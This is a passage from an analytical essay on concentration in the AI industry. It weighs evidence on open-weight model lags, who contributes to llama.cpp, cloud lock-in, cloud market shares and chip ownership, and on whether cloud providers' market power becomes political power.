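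Newer results for particular skills show a longer lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists six to seven months in cybersecurity, measured in October 2026, and about seven months in a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a lag of only four to five months on a set of narrow cybersecurity tasks in July, down from six to ten months in 2025. However, public benchmarks may understate the lag by almost a factor of two, according to *How far behind are open models*, which compares them with private ones.

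For many users, independence is worth using a model that is several months behind the best closed ones. When a laboratory runs an open-weight model on its own computer, nobody can raise the model's price or retire it in the middle of a study, and confidential data can stay in the building. Open-weight models also limit what the owners of closed models can charge. If customers can get slightly older quality without a licence fee, those owners can charge extra only for their lead and for convenience.

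David Gray Widder and co-authors reply that "open" AI still relies on concentrated resources. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026) summarises this earlier work as arguing that even a fully open model doesn't give people a meaningful part in AI development while a few firms hold most of the computing power needed to train and run them. Someone who downloads a model can use and adapt it, but has no say in whether its developer releases another.

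The size of the best open models supports part of this reply. Tunguz notes that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to four bits per parameter, it would need about 1,400 gigabytes, nearly ninety times the memory of a laptop with 16 gigabytes. Most people who want to use it will have to rent servers, though they can still choose which company to rent from.

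Smaller models are a better test of the case for freedom, because people can run them at home.

### Who controls local running

Lee and colleagues studied llama.cpp, a free program for running language models on a user's own machine. Georgi Gerganov started it in March 2023 to run Meta's LLaMA models on ordinary processors. One of these models beat GPT-3 on many benchmarks at roughly a tenth of its size. llama.cpp could store each parameter in as few as four bits, so a model with 7 billion parameters could fit into the memory of a normal computer. OpenAI had argued less than three years earlier that hardly anyone but larger companies could run its models, but hobbyists were now running comparable ones at home.

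To find out who shapes the program, Lee and colleagues collected 7,681 changes that its maintainers accepted between March 2023 and March 2026. They sorted the changes by the part of the code affected and identified contributors' employers from email addresses and profiles. They then read company announcements and developers' blogs to learn the motives behind the work.

They found that control had moved elsewhere. Individuals made about 65 per cent of the accepted changes in the earliest quarters but about 30 per cent by 2026, as companies and the core team took over more of the work. Vulkan is a part of the code meant to work with any maker's graphics chips. The chipmaker Nvidia at first had almost no involvement in it, but came to make about half of all changes to it. One of Nvidia's additions worked only on its own hardware, and another contributor promptly asked whether a version for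 all makers' chips could follow.

The companies that release models did little of the work needed to run them. Volunteers and the core team did most of it. Among the 69 model families with at least five accepted changes, the typical owner had contributed none of those changes.

In February 2026 that core team joined Hugging Face, the company whose website is the usual place to download open models. Anyone can still copy and modify llama.cpp for free, but Hugging Face now employs its main developers. The company also contributed the script that converts downloaded models into files llama.cpp can load. Lee and colleagues argue that this gives Hugging Face power over which models people find and how soon they can run them, without needing to restrict access.

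There is good evidence of a shift in who does the work, although counts of code changes measure effort, not how many people use the result. There is less evidence of dependence. Lee and colleagues don't measure how hard it would be for users to switch to another program or download site, and Hugging Face can't disable a model that someone already has. Hugging Face does influence defaults, but that influence is much weaker than OpenAI's power over an API customer.

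The study also does not show that the cloud giants control how people run models locally. Hugging Face's investors include Google and Amazon, but also several of their competitors, and the company reportedly turned down $500 million from Nvidia to avoid having one dominant backer. llama.cpp supports 36 model designs from Chinese companies, 20 from academic institutions and 18 from American Big Tech. People who run small models at home have largely escaped the dependence that Luitse and Denkena describe, but those who want to use the largest open models mostly still need someone else's servers.

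## Who controls the cloud, and what power that gives

Three companies receive most of the money spent on rented servers, and five own most of the world's AI chips. This supports step 2 of the argument, that a few companies control the infrastructure LLMs need. The evidence is more mixed for step 4, that everyone else comes to depend on them. Researchers have described in detail how cloud companies could make it hard for customers to leave, but have rarely measured how hard it is. The largest customers have also gained power of their own.

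### How a cloud company ties customers in

Luitse returned to the subject in her 2024 study of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. She retrieved old versions of their product pages from the Internet Archive, searched their corporate blogs for posts about AI, and added press releases and industry reports. The material covers January 2017 to April 2021. It starts in the year Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced a shift to an "AI first world", and ends before ChatGPT was released.

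Luitse studies infrastructural power, the power to set the conditions under which others build and use AI. She finds that the three companies pursued it through vertical integration, complementary innovation and abstraction.

Vertical integration means owning several layers of the same product. Google designed its own chip for neural networks, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), and outsiders could use it only by renting it through Google Cloud. Google also tuned TensorFlow, its free software for building neural networks, to run well on TPUs. Developers who chose TensorFlow could still use other chips, but they had a reason to prefer TPUs and therefore to rent from Google Cloud.

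Complementary innovation means turning general tools into services for a new industry. Amazon sold Comprehend, a service for analysing text, and then added Comprehend Medical, which uses language models trained on health data. Such a service can attract a hospital that would never have rented a bare server, and it gives Amazon influence over which AI tools hospitals use.

Abstraction hides complicated operations behind simple commands. All programmers rely on it, but it can leave customers unable to check what they are using. Google's AutoML services automatically build and test a neural network for customers who lack the expertise. Customers can send new inputs to the finished model through an API, but they have little control over how Google's system trains it. Microsoft offered a similar tool for building models by dragging and dropping components, but customers had to run the resulting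 models on an Azure service.

Luitse acknowledges that company documents are self-serving and that the details of control probably lie in contracts and terms of service. Her sources include nothing from customers, so they can't show how many hospitals bought Comprehend Medical or how many tried to leave. She usually writes that the companies "attempt" to exercise power, which her evidence supports. At least one of the ties has since loosened. Anthropic planned to buy a large number of TPUs in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, so renting from Google is no longer the only way to use them.

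All three mechanisms can lead to lock-in, a state in which changing supplier costs so much that customers stay. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* explains that these costs build up as customers adapt their data, workflows, security procedures and staff skills to one company's system.

Suppose a hospital pays $1 million a year for cloud services and a rival offers the same services for $850,000. If moving would cost $600,000, the hospital would need four years to earn that back. A hospital that expects to replace the system in three years would lose money by moving, so its supplier can keep charging more than the rival does. Economists call that extra income rent.

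### Shops, prompts and heavy assets

In *Big AI*, van der Vlist, Helmond and Ferrari (2024) catalogued 852 cloud products that Amazon, Microsoft and Google offered in January 2023. Only 86 were categorised as AI and machine learning, but the documentation of many others also mentioned AI: about 49 per cent of Google's products, 37 per cent of Microsoft's and 9 per cent of Amazon's. They use "Big AI" to mean the merging of AI with Big Tech's infrastructure and investments.

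Keyword counts are a crude measure because they record how a company describes its products, and Amazon may use the term less. More useful evidence comes from the online marketplaces where other firms sell software to each cloud company's customers. In June 2023 Microsoft's marketplace listed nearly 40,000 products, Amazon's about 33,000 and Google's about 6,400. A software firm may rent its machines from the same company that controls its access to buyers, which van der Vlist and colleagues call a "dual power".

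"The great Transformer" also illustrates reliance on the cloud with the AWS outage of 13 June 2023, which disrupted the Associated Press, McDonald's and Reddit. The outage is good evidence that large organisations need AWS to work from hour to hour, but it doesn't show whether they could move to another provider within a year.

Burkhardt and Rieder (2024), in *Foundation models are platform models*, treat prompting, or giving a model typed instructions, as a kind of programming, which makes the model a platform on which others build. An insurer that wanted software to sort its claims once had to collect labelled examples and train a model for that task. With an LLM, it can describe the task in plain language. The developer makes one very large investment, after which each new use needs much less work. Burkhardt and Rieder conclude that this strengthens Big Tech's dominance.

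Prompts may also weaken lock-in, because plain-language instructions are easier to take to another supplier than software written for a particular chip. In his contribution to *The Political Economy of AI as Platform* (2024), Rieder writes that the platform model's success "is not guaranteed", since many uses still need separate work on data, accuracy and security. He expects AI to fragment more than electricity or steam power did, partly because it touches on culturally contested matters.

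*Cloud Capitalism and the AI Transition* (Tan and Thelen, 2025) compares the cloud business with the older platform business it grew out of. Older platforms owned few physical assets, served mainly consumers and dominated the firms that worked with them, whereas cloud companies own a great deal of equipment, sell to other businesses and collaborate with partner firms. Tan and Thelen still describe the leading cloud firms as a "choke point" in the whole economy, because these firms reach into every part of it.

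The shift to heavy assets complicates step 4, because a company that has spent tens of billions of dollars on data centres needs customers to fill them, and a customer big enough to fill several can bargain.

### Who owns the machines

Figures for the cloud market usually come from Synergy Research Group, a market research firm. The table combines its figures for the third quarters of 2021, 2025 and 2026 from ITPro's *Amazon, Microsoft and Google lead the cloud market*, Synergy's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) and Haranas's *Cloud Market Share Q3* (2026).

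| Share of spending on cloud infrastructure | 2021 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 33% | 29% | 26% |
| Microsoft | 20% | 20% | 19% |
| Google | 10% | 13% | 16% |
| All three (2025 differs because of rounding) | 63% | 63% | 61% |
| Whole market, per quarter | $45 billion | $107 billion | $168 billion |

The three companies' combined share has hardly changed since the year Luitse and Denkena published their article, although the market has almost quadrupled. The companies have become more equal in size, mainly because Google's share has grown while Amazon's has shrunk. Comparisons over such a long period are rough because Synergy Research Group has changed how it treats Microsoft, as its *Cloud Market Growth Surge Continues in Q3* notes.

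Competition authorities often measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage share and adding up the results. The 2026 shares give about 1,360, well below the 1,800 threshold for a highly concentrated market in the 2023 US merger guidelines. This result is only indicative, because authorities would apply the test to a narrower market than global cloud spending. Still, the figure fits a market with three strong competitors better than one heading for monopoly.

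Cloud spending covers websites and storage as well as AI, so chip ownership is a better guide to who controls AI computing. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, though the data doesn't capture every owner. Google alone holds about a quarter of the total, equivalent to about five million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Most of Google's compute comes from its own TPUs.

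The best-known AI developers mostly rent their computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. Together with xAI, they probably had access to fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, out of roughly 16 million in operation worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Much of the rest serves the hardware owners' own products and other customers, which may limit any one developer's bargaining power.

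### When competition survives

A market with high costs can still have more than two sellers. Korinek and Vipra (2024) report "fierce competition among the leading players" in *Concentrating Intelligence*, their economic study of the market for LLMs and similar models, and attribute this competition to the technology itself.

Rising development costs reduce the number of developers a market can support only if they grow faster than what customers pay above running costs. Developing a model is a fixed cost, which a company pays before it serves its first customer. Suppose staying competitive costs each developer $2 billion a year, and customers pay all developers together $10 billion more than it costs to answer their requests. The market can then support five developers of equal size. If development costs rise to $20 billion each and customers' payments above running costs rise to $100 billion,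 it can still support five.

The calculation assumes that prices stay well above running costs. But *Up the Stack*, an essay on the economics of AI companies, argues that leading models are largely alike and easy to switch between. It expects competition to drive the price of using a model towards the cost of running it, "leaving little room for durable profits at the model layer". Developers then have a strong motive to sell something harder to replace, such as software built into a client's daily work, which the essay warns could lock businesses in.

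*Competition in Generative AI*, from the European think tank cep, raises a similar concern. It finds that model development has become more competitive, but sees a risk that personalisation will lock users in. An assistant that has learned a user's habits over years of conversations is hard to replace, even with a cleverer one.

For now, many businesses protect themselves by buying from several providers at once. *Contested Ground* (2025), a paper from the consultancy Charles River Associates, suggests that past experience of digital lock-in has made them wary. It also finds that the layers of the industry closer to the hardware are more concentrated than those closer to the customer.

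Buying from several model developers gives less protection if they all use the same cloud or chips. According to *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, the European Commission considered in a 2024 analysis that companies could gain market power through partnerships, or by controlling what AI developers need, such as cloud services, or the channels through which products reach users. A developer that rents cloud services from a company with a rival model depends on a competitor, and its customers may not notice.

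### Tenants who bargain with their landlords

Critics of step 4 can point out that some cloud customers have become providers themselves. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which had bought xAI earlier that year, entered Synergy's list of the ten largest cloud providers for the first time, Haranas reports. SpaceX had 3 per cent of the market, Anthropic 2 per cent and OpenAI around 1 per cent. Synergy's chief analyst, John Dinsdale, said such newcomers were disrupting the market and bringing in more investment, though he expected many to struggle to make a profit and some to merge.

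These developers are also enormous customers. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Epoch AI notes that between them they rent from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle, the specialist provider CoreWeave and others. They can use the competition among these suppliers to negotiate better terms, and OpenAI's renegotiated contract with Microsoft suggests that this works.

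Even the AI Now Institute, a critic of the industry, describes partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers as moving from exclusivity to "mutual dependence" in *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose*, though it adds that Amazon, Microsoft and Google keep advantages in data, talent and routes to market that Oracle and CoreWeave lack. Competitors can depend on each other too. *'The Gang's All Here' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) says that Anthropic is the biggest customer of Musk's company, which develops competing models. Klein (2026) even writes in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* that the AI developers "are becoming hyperscalers", the industry's word for the largest data-centre operators.

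Cloud companies also have a powerful supplier, Nvidia. Van der Vlist and colleagues put its share of the global market for graphics processors at more than 80 per cent, and they see the chips that Google, Amazon and Meta have designed as a response to Nvidia's dominance.

This is strong evidence against the idea that the cloud companies can dictate terms to everyone, but weaker evidence against dependence. Anthropic's 2 per cent makes it a competitor in selling cloud services, but it runs those services mostly on other companies' hardware. Few customers can bargain as Anthropic does. The hospital with a $1 million bill can't offer to fill a data centre, and it benefits from competition among the cloud companies only if it can afford to move.

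Chinese companies do more to widen the choice of models, especially open-weight ones, than the choice of places to run them. Alibaba has 4 per cent of the cloud market, and six other Chinese firms have around 1 per cent each. About 10 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has gone to China, compared with 72 per cent to the United States, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

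### From market power to political power

Cecilia Rikap makes the boldest claim. According to Jacobin's account of her book, Amazon, Google and Microsoft rule modern capitalism, and most of the companies and states that tried to do without them gave up because of the cost and the risk of falling behind.

*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, Marcin Marciniak's paper on human rights in the European Union, argues for a narrower claim that is easier to test. It holds that market power becomes "private governance" when a company's contracts and technical choices settle matters of public importance and the people affected can hardly negotiate. For example, a provider's terms of service can decide which research its customers may do or when they lose their accounts.

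On this view, the danger to people's rights is greatest when four conditions coincide:

- People need the service to take part in economic or social life.
- The provider is difficult to replace.
- It makes its decisions out of public view.
- Nobody can effectively review those decisions.

A company that uses an LLM to draft advertisements meets hardly any of these conditions. A benefits office that uses a proprietary system to assess claims could meet all four, and the claimants would bear the consequences although they never chose the supplier. Size alone is not one of the conditions, and Marciniak states that concentration does not in itself violate human rights. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights binds EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law, but it does not make every business decision grounds for a case against a company. The paper reviews selected examples, so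 it can show how private governance might arise but not how common it is.

Some of the argument's best examples concern electricity. A company that plans several large data centres can affect the planning of a whole power network, and it can choose which country to build in. In parts of London where data centres compete for grid connections, limited capacity has delayed new housing. But public authorities have pushed back. Ireland's energy regulator adopted a new policy for connecting data centres, Ohio introduced special tariffs to make large users carry more of the risk, and a Chilean court required one project's assessment to include its effects on the climate. Governments can also withhold supply by restricting exports of chips and cloud services, and companies can do so by refusing to do business in a country.

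The decisions in Ireland, Ohio and Chile count against Rikap's word "rulers". But governments are weaker where they lack expertise. Marciniak points out that a state may keep its formal authority and still be unable to check the systems it uses in health care, education or policing. It then can't tell whether it needs to change supplier, so its legal power to do so is of little use.

Tan and Thelen describe a "techno-nationalist alliance" between industry leaders and the state that grew out of the cloud business. If they are right, American companies' control of the cloud can also serve the American government. A European ministry that runs its systems on a US cloud then has to consider US government policy as well as its supplier's terms.
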